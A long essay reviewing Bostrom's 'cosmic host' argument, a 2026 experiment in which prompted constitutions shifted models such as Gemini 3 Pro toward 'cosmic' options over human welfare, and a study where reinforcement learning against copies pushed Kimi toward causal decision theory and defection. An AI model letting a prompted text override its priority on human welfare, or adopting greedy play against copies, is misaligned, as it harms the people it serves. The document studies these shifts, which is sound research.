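Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) concerns agents who reason alike, however powerful they are. Bostrom instead asks whether we should respect the norms of a "cosmic host", which he defines by its power.

His case that a host exists doesn't depend on there being aliens in the observable universe, which he considers arguably unlikely. If space is flat or curves outwards, and has no unusual shape or special regions, it is infinite and contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some theories of cosmic inflation and string theory would add other universes.

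The prudential reason to follow the host's norms is that our interests may depend on how it responds to our conduct. It may control places we care about, or we may come within its reach later. Bostrom offers several moral reasons too:

- The host's norms, or an idealised version of them, might be part of what morality is.
- We might owe the host the consideration that we owe other people. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment on a train has asked to keep the window open, you may have moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it.
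- The host might know better. Its members would far outstrip us in nearly every other field of knowledge, so it would be odd if our own species, with its troubled history, were the more reliable judge of right and wrong.

The train comparison differs from our situation in an important way, because the other passengers have told you what they want. Bostrom admits that we often don't know what the host's norms require. This is one reason he thinks the host may want us to build superintelligence, which would be better at working out the norms and acting on them. A superintelligence aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist.

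Bostrom suggests that the host may care more about how cooperative a new superintelligence is than about what it wants. Its cooperativeness might depend on its decision theory and on whether a modest share of resources would satisfy it. Humans, for example, would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI that always wanted more would be harder to cooperate with.

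His view of timing is more controversial. He thinks the host probably wouldn't much mind a delay of a few decades, but would mind one that made humanity more likely never to build superintelligence. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead voluntarily stops to check its safety mechanisms. In the other, campaigners persuade governments to ban running advanced models worldwide. He thinks the ban is more likely to become permanent, because attitudes may harden and enforcement agencies may grow. But he is very unsure whether superintelligence built sooner would be more or less agreeable to the host, so his argument doesn't support rushing.

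### Where could cosmic norms come from?

Bostrom's argument assumes, among other things, that advanced civilisations are rational, that some can coordinate on a huge scale, that they have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole, and that some of those preferences bind us. Whether any of them bind us depends on how the norms arise, which could happen in at least three ways.

Civilisations that meet could negotiate, trade or fight, and develop norms much as countries do. But messages between stars are slow, and each side could verify only what happened near their shared border. Rules about borders might emerge, but rules about how a civilisation treats its own citizens would be hard to enforce. If one side were far stronger, it could impose its will. The weaker side would have a prudential reason to obey, but much less of a moral one, because a rule that rests only on force is not a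 shared norm.

A civilisation might also use promises and threats to influence regions it doesn't govern. Norms could arise this way only if influence took fewer resources than conquest and others believed that commitments would still hold thousands of years later.

Civilisations that never meet might predict one another's policies and settle on the same ones. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) would be one way for this to happen, so the idea relies on the same unknown correlations between decisions. It also requires aliens to reason in ways that resemble ours. Octopuses are intelligent and dexterous but have never developed science, and intelligent life elsewhere might never take up decision theory.

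These routes would probably produce different norms, so even if we could prove that a host exists, we wouldn't know which norms to follow. ECL's cooperators would aim for a compromise that weights their values impartially. Bostrom leaves open whether the weights go by civilisation, energy, power or something else, and he says that we shouldn't insist on whichever scheme seems fairest to us. The host may also be a minority of advanced civilisations. Others might hide, lose interest in the rest of the universe, or hibernate for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. If most of them did, the preferences of the few that sought influence would have a weaker claim to be everyone's norms.

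A superintelligence might not be able to resolve all this by thinking harder, because finding out whether other civilisations exist and what they are like may require observations, such as those made with telescopes.

### Judging an answer about ECL

Since nobody can check whether distant civilisations cooperate, the best test of a model's answer is whether it changes for the right reasons. Suppose a researcher tells a model that it advises a civilisation that follows EDT, with a billion distant agents on each side and the values of b, s and d. A competent model should respond to changes in the problem as follows:

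| Change to the problem | Effect on the case for helping |
|---|---|
| b rises from 3 to 6 | Much stronger |
| The number of agents rises a thousandfold | Almost none |
| Both correlations fall by half | Almost none |
| Only the correlation with agents who share the civilisation's values falls by half | Much stronger |
| The agents it helps can't repay it, but others in a similar position can | None |
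| The civilisation learns what the distant agents have already chosen | Disappears under EDT, but may survive under UDT |
| The civilisation follows CDT and gives no weight to other theories | Disappears |

A model that has learned only the general idea would probably get the second row wrong by answering that a bigger universe strengthens the case for cooperation. A competent answer to a question without numbers should specify which correlations it assumes and the basis for its claims about what distant agents value. It should also make clear that even if cooperation is worthwhile among similar agents, it doesn't follow that humans should obey powerful ones.

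## What do models choose when human interests and cosmic norms conflict?

Bostrom argues that if a cosmic host exists, an exclusive focus on human welfare "may be objectionable and unwise". But developers train chatbots mainly to be helpful and harmless to people. The exploratory 2026 study that recorded models discussing Bostrom's paper was part of a project called *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*. It also gave about a dozen language models 30 scenarios in which doing what a host would presumably want conflicts with protecting humans or reducing suffering. The models answered first on their own and then with a constitution in the prompt.

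### How the experiment worked

Language models wrote the scenarios, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. Each scenario is a couple of hundred words long and offers a human-welfare option, a suffering-reduction option and a cosmic option. A fourth, "proceduralist" option wasn't used in the tests. The model being tested names its first and last choices. *What can we say about the cosmic host* compares the dilemmas to Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of a single child.

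In a scenario called the Empathy Engine, a machine simulates trillions of agents who suffer intensely. Keeping it running has only speculative future benefits. The cosmic option keeps the engine running for the sake of cosmic coordination. The suffering-reduction option prioritizes sparing the agents, and the human-welfare option prioritizes humans. Without a constitution, the models tended to keep the engine running, although they avoided the cosmic option in most scenarios.

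The constitutions came from a "moral parliament", in which delegates for rival ethical views work out a common position. The starting text had 37 clauses and imitated the human-centred constitution that Anthropic described publicly in 2022 and 2023. Six language-model delegates each amended every clause, producing 222 amendments. Five represented Kantian ethics, consequentialism, contractualism, virtue ethics and the Kyoto School, a Japanese movement that combined Buddhist and Western thought. The sixth represented the cosmic host and its norms of acausal coordination. Another model then merged the amendments into one statement of values, written as if the host had either a 10% or a 90% chance of existing. The finished constitutions were more than ten times as long as a scenario.

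*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* also describes these percentages as the cosmic delegate's voting weight, which is different from confidence that a host exists. Someone could be 90% sure that there is a host and still give its wishes little weight.

The 90% constitution gives "lexical priority" to preventing the most severe suffering, meaning that preventing it comes first however much else is at stake. So the constitution isn't a simple instruction to obey the host, either.

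A third text, the policy constitution, combines ideas from UDT and FDT with Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same rule and John Rawls's proposal that people should choose the rules of society without knowing their place in it. It doesn't mention aliens, simulations or human welfare.

### Choices without a constitution

A model that picked at random would put the cosmic option first a third of the time. All of the leading companies' models did so less often:

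| Model | Main tendency | Cosmic option first |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | Most open to the cosmic option | 18% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | Human welfare (about 73%) | 3% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Human welfare (53%), then suffering (40%) | 7% |
| **GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4** | Reducing suffering | 0–11% |

There were 30 scenarios, so these percentages correspond to five or six cosmic choices for Gemini 3 Pro and one or two for each version of Opus. The open-weight models, such as Qwen3 and Kimi K2, divided their choices more evenly among the three options.

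Nearly all the models usually ranked the cosmic option last. Gemini also ranked it last 66% of the time, but ranked it second only 16% of the time. It tended to either favour the cosmic option or reject it, depending on the scenario. The researcher suspects that Gemini was responding to the details of each story, while the other models were applying a general preference for humans or against suffering.

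### What the constitutions changed

Gemini 3 Pro moved in both directions, depending on which constitution it had read:

| Text in Gemini 3 Pro's prompt | Cosmic first | Cosmic last | Cosmic second |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 18% | 66% | 16% |
| **10% constitution** | 3% | Nearly always | Almost never |
| **90% constitution** | 35% | 53% | 12% |
| **Policy constitution** | 43% | 47% | 10% |

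The figure of 35% is close to what random choice would produce, but the model probably wasn't just confused by a long and strange document. A confused model would also put the cosmic option second about a third of the time, and Gemini did so in only 12% of its answers.

Gemini's drop at 10% credence is hard to explain as a calculation of stakes. Suppose that the cosmic option does V units of good if the host exists, and the human-welfare option does H units either way. At 90% credence, the cosmic option is better when V is more than about 1.1 times H. At 10%, V must be more than 10 times H. The scenarios often set enormous stakes against more local human ones, so one would expect a good number of them to pass both thresholds. Yet with the 10% constitution, Gemini chose the cosmic option in about one scenario out of 30. It seems to have treated the constitution as a list of priorities to follow,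 without multiplying the host's probability by what was at stake. (In two panel conversations, Gemini misreported the same constitution as expressing much more confidence in the host.)

Three Claude models read the 90% constitution, and their first choices changed in different ways. The figures are percentage points and don't all sum to zero because of rounding:

| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Cosmic |
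|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Opus 4.5 responded to the constitution mostly by shifting towards reducing suffering, which the constitution puts first, and barely moved towards the cosmic option. GPT-5.1 and the version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering chose the cosmic option less often after reading the 90% constitution, possibly for the same reason. Counting only cosmic choices would make all of these models look hard to steer. Scoring each answer by whether it fits what the constitution prescribes would be fairer.

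The Empathy Engine scenario shows how a model's overall score can hide changes in individual answers. With the 90% constitution in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 all switched from keeping the engine running to sparing the simulated agents. Most of them cited the lexical priority in their explanations. Opus 4.6 had originally made the cosmic choice in about two of the 30 scenarios (7%), and this switch removed one of them. It ended with about three, so it must have gained roughly two in other scenarios. Its overall score therefore changed by only 3 points, although its answer changed in at least three scenarios.

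Qwen3's explanation was that similar agents across possible worlds would destroy the basis for cosmic coordination if they all accepted suffering as collateral damage. This uses the constitution's own case for cooperation to reject the cosmic option. The version of Qwen3 that doesn't reason before answering kept the engine running. This suggests that reasoning helped the model identify a conflict within the constitution, but the comparison comes from a single scenario, and a model's explanation may not reflect what drove its choice.

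Across all the scenarios, early results suggest that extra reasoning under the 90% constitution made Gemini more likely to choose the cosmic option and Qwen3 less likely, so it doesn't seem to lead models towards the same answer.

### Is Gemini's shift larger than chance?

Most of the tests used three runs of the 30 scenarios, which gives 90 answers for each model and constitution. The size of the random error depends on whether those are really 90 separate pieces of evidence. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each estimated from n independent answers, the standard error of the difference is

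√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Consider Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 18% to 35%:

- If all 90 answers are independent, the standard error is 6.5 points and the rise is 2.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.
- If the scenario entirely determines the answer, repeating it adds nothing and n is 30. The standard error is then 11.2 points and the rise is 1.5 standard errors, which chance would produce about 13% of the time.

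The second calculation is probably closer to the truth, because Gemini's tendency to rank the cosmic option either first or last seems to depend heavily on the scenario. The same issue applies to the bootstrap confidence intervals in *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, which come from repeatedly resampling the data. Resampling individual answers would make the results look more certain than resampling whole scenarios.

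Gemini saw the same scenarios with and without the constitution, so one can also compare its answers scenario by scenario, which neither calculation does. A rise of 17 points is a net gain of about five scenarios. Gemini abandoned the cosmic option in at least one scenario, the Empathy Engine, so it must have adopted it in at least six others. If the constitution had no effect, each of those seven changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as six to one would happen 12.5% of the time. This assumes Gemini has one settled answer per scenario in each condition. If more answers changed in both directions, the evidence for an effect would be even weaker.

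The comparison between the two constitutions is much stronger. Gemini chose the cosmic option 3% of the time with one and 35% with the other. This 32-point difference is about 3.5 standard errors even if n is only 30. Since both prompts contained a long constitution that the same six delegates had amended, this is good evidence that the constitution's content affected Gemini's choices.

It is less clear that Gemini is easier to steer than Claude. Gemini 3 Pro's shift was 14 points larger than Opus 4.6's, but the standard error of that difference is about 13 points if n is 30, and about 8 if n is 90. The researcher also noticed Gemini because it shifted more than other companies' models, and the largest shift among a dozen models is likely to be partly due to chance. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash shifted even more than Pro, which makes a real difference between the families more plausible.

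Running the same scenarios more often would help only a little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real shift from 18% to 35%, a researcher would need about 100 independent scenarios. Detecting a shift as small as Opus 4.6's, from 7% to 10%, would take more than 1,300.

### Decision theory or vocabulary?

A model might choose the cosmic option because it followed the constitution's reasoning about cooperation, or because that option sounded most like a long text it had read about aliens and simulators. The policy constitution omits the cosmic vocabulary, which tests whether the shift disappears.

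For several models, the shift towards the cosmic option grew:

| Model | 90% constitution | Policy constitution |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | +17 | +25 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | +12 | +26 |
| **OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct** | +7 | +20 |

Gemini 3 Flash also chose the cosmic option 18 points more often with the policy constitution than with the 90% constitution. For Claude Opus 4.6, the difference was only 3 points. The 8-point gap for Gemini 3 Pro is well within chance. None of these models shifted less with the policy constitution, so a constitution evidently doesn't need cosmic vocabulary to produce a large shift.

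The researcher concludes that Gemini is processing the decision-theoretic structure of the argument. The result doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the policy constitution also leaves out the rule that gives preventing suffering lexical priority. At least four of the 30 scenarios are especially sensitive to that rule. Four scenarios amount to 13 percentage points, so removing the rule could account for all of Gemini 3 Pro's extra 8 points and nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's extra 14.

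The missing rule less easily explains the whole 25-point rise from baseline, since Gemini's baseline prompt had no such rule either. Another possible cause is that the policy constitution doesn't mention human welfare, so Gemini may have interpreted it as allowing less concern for people than usual. The scenarios and their options also still contained many cosmic terms, and a model picking the option that best matched an abstract text about cooperation might well have chosen the cosmic one.

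Even if Gemini did follow the reasoning, it could have picked the cosmic option because it seemed the most impartial, without reasoning about decision theory or giving any weight to correlated choices or a host. Someone choosing rules from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing whether she will be a human or an alien, has no reason to favour humans, even if she follows CDT.

A control with scrambled text would help to separate these explanations. The researcher proposes a constitution with about the same length and layout but with subtly incoherent content. If Gemini still shifted strongly towards the cosmic option, it would be hard to credit the decision theory. Another useful text would keep the aliens and simulators but drop the reasoning about policies. The explanations make different predictions:

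| Explanation | Policy constitution | Cosmic vocabulary only | Scrambled policy constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini follows the reasoning about policies** | Large shift | Small shift | Small shift |
| **Gemini matches cosmic vocabulary** | Small shift | Large shift | Small shift |
| **Any long text that omits human welfare weakens its defaults** | Large shift | Large shift | Large shift |

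The large shift with the policy constitution is evidence against the second explanation, but it doesn't help us choose between the first and the third. The 10% constitution doesn't help either, because it gives human welfare much more weight than the 90% constitution does.

### Parallel shifts on Newcomb-like questions

The researcher also looked for evidence of reasoning outside the scenarios, using 81 attitude questions from the 2024 version of DTBench. If the 90% constitution led a model to think in acausal terms, it should also make the model agree with EDT more often. In four of the leading companies' models, agreement with EDT did rise:

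| Model | Agreement with EDT | Cosmic option first |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | +29 | +17 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | +20 | More than +17 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | +12 | +4 |
| **GPT-5.1** | +6 | Fell |

With 81 independent questions, the standard error of a change is at most about 8 points. Gemini 3 Pro's rise is at least 3.7 standard errors, so it is stronger evidence than the model's shift in the scenarios. Claude's rise is about 1.5 standard errors and GPT's is less than one, unless their starting rates were close to 0% or 100%.

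The two Gemini models moved most on both tests, and the change in their decision theory may have caused the change in their scenario choices. But the constitution both endorses acausal cooperation and asks for cosmic norms to have weight, so a model that readily adopts whatever its prompt recommends would move on both tests even if its decision theory had no effect on its choices. To test this, a researcher could give the model a short text that argues only for EDT and see whether it then picks the cosmic option more often.

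Accepting evidential decision theory (EDT) doesn't commit anyone to obeying a powerful host, so there is no strong reason to expect a model that moves towards EDT to move as far towards the cosmic option. It is therefore consistent for Opus 4.5 to have moved only slightly towards the cosmic option while moving further towards EDT.

The open models' results are another reason for caution. Qwen3 and Kimi K2 changed their answers to a question that checks whether a model recognises EDT but otherwise hardly moved, so they may have known what the theory was without applying it. OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct moved towards the cosmic option in the scenarios but away from EDT on the questions. The reasoning version of OLMo mostly answered the questions with confused or rambling replies that gave no clear answer. Yet in the scenarios it shifted towards the cosmic option by 29 to 33 points with both the 90%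 and the policy constitutions, more than Gemini 3 Pro did. Evidently, a model can shift a long way in the scenarios without being able to handle simpler problems that use the same reasoning.

### A test written by models

Nobody knows what a cosmic host would want, so the cosmic option in each scenario is a guess by the model that wrote it. Other guesses are at least as reasonable. *What can we say about the cosmic host* proposes a minimal set of norms that cooperative civilisations might share. These civilisations would keep their beliefs accurate, give some moral weight to every being that can be harmed, prioritise preventing extreme suffering over adding mild pleasures, cooperate in proportion to how strongly their decisions correlate, and avoid irreversible steps.

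By those norms, sparing the agents in the Empathy Engine is arguably the cosmic option. GPT's steady preference for reducing suffering might then be closer to the host's wishes than Gemini's choices. The percentages measure how often a model agrees with the scenario writer's idea of cosmic norms, which is much narrower than willingness to respect a host. Asking several people to label the options independently, without seeing the original labels, would show how widely people share that idea.

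The scenarios' science-fiction settings may also affect models' answers. Models are trained on a great deal of science fiction, and many of its plots warn against sacrificing people to a grand cosmic purpose. A model that recognises such a plot may answer as the story's hero would. Other models may misinterpret settings so unlike those they encounter in ordinary use, yet still give answers that look considered. Researchers could present the same conflict without the science-fiction setting, stating plainly the harm to humans and the benefit to others. If a model's choices changed when only the setting did, its answers to the original stories would reveal little about its priorities.

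Claude Opus and Sonnet also wrote most of the text of the 10% and 90% constitutions, and Opus picked out the explanations that the models gave for their Empathy Engine choices. Opus 4.6 was among the hardest models to steer, which suggests that models don't simply favour writing from their own family. The choice of writer still mattered, because when the researcher had Gemini write a constitution at 90% credence, some models chose human welfare more often with Gemini's version than with Claude's, while others didn't. A constitution's effect therefore depends on more than its stated credence, since two writers can turn the same credence into quite different priorities.

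### Later models

Google retired Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, and the researcher repeated part of the experiment on its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without a constitution, the new model chose the cosmic option less often and gave more weight to human welfare and suffering, which brought it closer to Claude and GPT. The 90% constitution moved the new model by 12 points and the older one by 17. The policy constitution moved the new model by 26 points and the older one by 25.

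The researcher suggests that Google's safety training changed other things about the model but not its decision-theoretic reasoning. This would explain the pattern, but so would chance, because the fall from 17 points to 12 is less than half a standard error if the 30 scenarios are the independent units. The rerun does show that the policy constitution had a large effect on a second version of Gemini Pro.

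Both versions are now well behind the best models. The older one ranked first of 147 models on Epoch AI's general capability index when it came out in November 2025 and is now tied for 59th of 248, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*. Its successor is tied for 42nd, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. The other models in the experiment also date from 2025 and early 2026.

The results can't be assumed to hold for newer models, even within a family. With no constitution, Claude Opus 4.6 chose human welfare about 20 percentage points less often than Opus 4.5, a bigger difference than the 90% constitution made to either model. A rerun would need to measure each new model's baseline before testing how much a constitution changes its choices.

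## Can training change a model's decision theory?

A constitution in a prompt affects a model's answers only while it remains there, but training changes the model itself and sometimes shifts views that nobody was trying to change. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an August 2026 experiment in which researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to score points against copies of itself, then asked it which decision theory is correct.

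### How the grading discourages cooperation

The researchers used 32 prompts, each a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between Kimi and another run of Kimi with the same prompt. Most were short stories about fishing boats, climbers or rival shops. Others hid the dilemma in a trivial task, such as writing a haiku, where mentioning a river counted as cooperating. None contained words like "prisoner" or "cooperate", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

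At each step of training, Kimi attempted every prompt 16 times. An attempt's grade was the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15 attempts. Training then made attempts above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to their distance from the average.

Suppose 12 of the 16 attempts cooperate and 4 defect, with the payoffs used earlier (1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 2 and −1 when only one player defects):

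- A cooperator faces 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, so it averages (11 × 1 − 4 × 1) / 15 = 7/15, or about 0.47.
- A defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, so it averages (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 24/15, or 1.6.
- The group's average is (12 × 7/15 + 4 × 24/15) / 16 = 0.75.

Each cooperator is 0.28 below the average and each defector is 0.85 above it, so training makes cooperation rarer.

The same happens with any other mix. If k attempts cooperate, a defector averages 2k/15 and a cooperator averages [(k − 1) − (16 − k)] / 15 = (2k − 17)/15, so the defector always scores 17/15 more. Training therefore reduces k, which drives the group's average of k/16 towards zero, although every attempt would score 1 if they all cooperated.

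When all the attempts in a group make the same choice, the model learns nothing from them, because each attempt's score equals the group's average. A model that never defected would therefore never learn to defect. Kimi sometimes defected, however, and the researchers had chosen prompts on which its initial rate of cooperation varied. Training converged after 70 steps, or about 36,000 attempts.

On half of the prompts, defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points instead of 2. The gap on those prompts is (8k + 17)/15 when k attempts cooperate, or about 7.5 points when 12 do, so the pressure to defect is much stronger. Constant cooperation is also no longer the best policy. If each run independently cooperates with probability c, both score 9c − 8c² points on average, which is 1 at c = 1 but about 2.5 at c = 9/16. Some defection would therefore raise scores on these prompts, but the pressure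 to defect continues below c = 9/16, until both runs always defect and score nothing.

### What changed

When asked for its overall favourite decision theory in 1,000 samples, Kimi named CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. On 24 of the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, its answer changed from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, while 2 answers changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split that uneven would happen about once in 100,000 times. Kimi still got almost 90% of the capability questions right, so it could still work out what the theories recommend.

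Training changed Kimi's answers most on a question about the game it had trained on. The question was whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, and Kimi's answer was yes in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 after.

The effect seems weaker on questions less like the training game. Of the 24 benchmark answers that moved towards CDT, 3 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties and 3 involved a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating pays only if others cooperate too. The other 3 were abstract, as were both answers that moved towards EDT. This leaves a net shift of one abstract answer towards CDT, so the evidence that Kimi's abstract views shifted comes mainly from the open question about its favourite theory.

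The benchmark count can also miss changes because it uses only one sampled answer per question. For example, Kimi's response to the question that mentions LessWrong users' preference for one-boxing was counted as an unchanged EDT answer, although Kimi had become more than twice as likely to choose CDT on that question.

Kimi's remark about "wannabe rationalists", in reply to the same question, came from an earlier run in which the researchers kept changing the games. The final model gave little sign of general hostility:

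- It said that LessWrong users are systematically overconfident in 58 of 100 samples, down from 80 before training.
- About a dozen other questions about its attitude to the forum found no large effects.
- Among its answers favouring CDT, just over a third criticised LessWrong using a term from a list of 25 hostile ones. Before training, just over half did.

Kimi's overall sentiment towards LessWrong did fall slightly, probably because more of its answers favoured CDT, and such answers tend to be more critical of the forum.

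Mentioning LessWrong could reverse the effect of training. When asked whether the forum recommends irrational behaviour in the twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered no in all 20 samples, both before and after training. In its chain of thought, the trained model reasoned its way to the conclusion that cooperation is rational, which it denied in 18 of 20 samples when the question didn't mention the forum. Evidently it could still produce the argument for cooperating and accept it. Training may have changed which argument Kimi uses first more than it changed any settled view.

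### Did Kimi become a follower of CDT?

Defecting against a twin doesn't by itself show that a model follows CDT, because with the original payoffs EDT also recommends defecting unless the twin is more than 75% likely to match. Suppose a model thinks its rate of cooperation is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Deciding to cooperate is then evidence for a high rate, but it raises the probability that the twin cooperates only to two thirds, so EDT recommends defecting. EDT also recommends defecting if the model knows its rate exactly, because its choice is then no evidence about what the twin will do. EDT recommends cooperating if the model thinks its rate is probably close to either 0% or 100%. On the prompts with the 10-point payoff, EDT recommends cooperating only if the twin is more than 92% likely to match.

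Some commenters on the experiment think FDT would also recommend defecting, given how the training worked. One suggested that Kimi moved towards CDT partly because CDT's argument for defecting is simpler, and partly because people associate defection in prisoner's dilemmas with CDT. The transcripts fit this suggestion. In the price-setting example, where the untrained Kimi held its price, the fully trained model noted that its rival was an identical copy, reasoned that both would see that cutting the price is better whatever the other does, and cut its price. Training had rewarded attempts that ended in defection, and many of those presumably contained CDT's argument.

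Another commenter doubts that a model has a true view on decision theory. They think a model that names FDT is guessing what the user wants to hear, since people who bring up such a niche theory tend to like it. This may explain some of the answers of untrained models, but it doesn't easily explain the change in Kimi, because the questions gave the same clues about the user before and after training.

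### Why reinforcement learning favours CDT

Reinforcement learning usually improves a model's choices against opponents that the training treats as fixed. Causal decision theory makes the same assumption when it holds the twin's move constant. The trained Kimi would outscore the original against any fixed opponent, even though it does worse against a copy of itself than the original does against its own copy.

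Bell, Linsefors and colleagues worked out the theory behind this in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how often the agent one-boxes and fills the opaque box with that probability. A full opaque box holds 10 points, and the other box always holds 5. An agent that always one-boxes earns 10 points, and one that always two-boxes earns 5. But at any given rate of one-boxing, the agent earns 5 points more on average when it takes both boxes than when it takes one. A learner that keeps trying both therefore learns to two-box more often, which leads the predictor to leave the opaque box empty more often.

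Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given how the environment has responded to that policy. They proved that any policy a learner of this kind settles on must be ratifiable. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to two-box. In a game against a copy, a policy is ratifiable only if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing its move alone. The only ratifiable policy in the twin prisoner's dilemma is therefore to defect.

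The theorem covers algorithms that learn a value for each action. Kimi's training instead adjusted the probabilities of its attempts directly, but the arithmetic of the 16 attempts gives the same result. The result has the same exception under both methods, since a learner that stops trying two-boxing or defecting can keep one-boxing or cooperating indefinitely.

None of this implies that a model will follow CDT outside training, let alone endorse it. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* argues that reward-seeking AIs will probably follow CDT, because training selects for actions that cause reward. A reply on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that a model that understood its situation might instead follow FDT, reasoning that its actions are evidence about its surroundings once it is in use but not during training. Kimi's answers are some evidence for Mallen's prediction,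 but they may not show how it would act.

The same reply shows that the details of training matter a lot. If developers gave both twins the same random seed, the twins would always make the same choice. Cooperating would then earn 1 point and defecting 0, so training would reward cooperation. A developer who trained several models and kept whichever scored best against copies of itself would also favour cooperators, at least with the original payoffs.

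### Does ordinary training have this effect?

The researchers designed the experiment to make the effect easy to observe, and they think companies are very unlikely to train their models on games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. In more realistic tasks, success may depend on CDT-style reasoning only slightly or only some of the time. But companies may train their models on far more than 36,000 multi-agent attempts. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

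The evidence is stronger that such training changes how models play. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families on three games that can be played for mutual benefit or for oneself. When each agent learned from its own reward, all the models ended up playing greedily. In one game, the agents told each other honestly how much they valued some coins, and then each tried to take them all.

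Ordinary training can reduce cooperation even when it includes no such games. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small models at three stages: after pretraining, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds. In one game, players could pay to benefit two others. With the most generous payoffs and up to 40 past rounds visible, the pretrained versions cooperated about 54% of the time. This fell to 16% after fine-tuning and 12% after the last stage.

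These results probably have a different cause from Kimi's. Most of the drop in cooperation came with the fine-tuning on examples, before any reinforcement learning, so competition between copies can't explain it. The pretrained versions also cooperated 53% to 54% of the time whatever the payoffs were, which suggests they may have been close to guessing. Some of the apparent loss of cooperation could therefore be models learning to take the game's payoffs into account.

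*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that models trained to reason at length cooperated less than traditional ones in games where players contribute to a shared pool. But none of these studies shows a change in which decision theory a model endorses. On DTBench, more capable models have tended to agree with EDT more, which is the opposite of what one would expect if companies' training strongly favoured CDT. A developer of the benchmark takes the trend as evidence that companies aren't yet doing much of the relevant kind of multi-agent training. Another possibility is that they are doing it with shared rewards, which don't favour defection.

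The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that toy experiments with current models can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. It recommends studying specific properties of agents instead of simulating whole scenarios. Sympathy for CDT is one such property, and developers could measure it in both stated views and behaviour before and after each round of training. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of how similar two models are can induce them to cooperate. A follower of EDT should respond to such signals in a one-shot dilemma, while a self-interested follower of CDT should ignore them. If multi-agent training made a model less responsive to similarity, that would be a sign that its behaviour had shifted towards CDT.

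### Possible remedies

The simplest way to stop the training from favouring defection is to grade each attempt on the sum of both players' points. Mutual cooperation then earns 2, a mixed pair earns 1 and mutual defection earns 0, so cooperating adds a point whatever the twin does. This might not make a model more sympathetic to EDT, because CDT also recommends cooperating when the reward is shared. Commenters on the Kimi experiment disagree about whether it would.

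Shared rewards can also make a model easy to exploit. When Piche and colleagues trained agents on summed rewards in the coin game, pairs of these agents earned about 50 points each, close to the maximum. But when one played against a greedy agent, it earned 17.5 points and the greedy agent earned 50.6. Another training method, Advantage Alignment, produced agents that mostly cooperated with each other but punished greed, though 2 of its 8 training runs still ended in greedy play. Punishment requires later rounds, so it can't be used in a single game against a twin.

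Developers could instead teach a model to choose the policy it would want all its copies to follow. The Kimi researchers say this would defeat their training set-up, because the model would always cooperate and leave no defections to reinforce. That is true of the prompts with the original payoffs, but on the half that pay 10 points, the best policy is to cooperate 9 times in 16, so the model would defect in some attempts and training would reinforce those defections. The researchers acknowledge this weakness for a hypothetical payoff of 4, where the best policy is to cooperate 75% of the time. They suggest giving the model a random number generator, so that it can mix its choices reliably without learning to randomise internally, a skill they think could be dangerous.

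A third approach is to tell the model to follow CDT during the games, in the hope that it will attribute its behaviour to the instruction and not follow CDT elsewhere. *Inoculation prompting* describes the general method, which is to train a model on bad behaviour while requesting that behaviour in the prompt, so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. The instruction could backfire by producing more defections for training to reinforce. Mallen describes another problem, seen in a different experiment, where a random string in the prompt worked about as well as a real instruction. The model had apparently learned to behave badly whenever the string was there. A model trained this way might still follow CDT whenever a task looked like its training games, and such tasks could include real work alongside its own copies.

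Finally, developers could directly train a model to use the decision theory they want. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), from Microsoft, fine-tuned models to state how likely each outcome is and then choose the action with the highest expected utility. The skill often carried over to subjects and wordings that the models hadn't trained on. Developers could plausibly override an accidental shift towards CDT in this way, although a model can choose well among ordinary gambles without favouring either CDT or EDT. Developers would also have to decide which theory to teach, and a mistake could matter more if later AI systems inherited it.

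## By what routes could these views affect the world?

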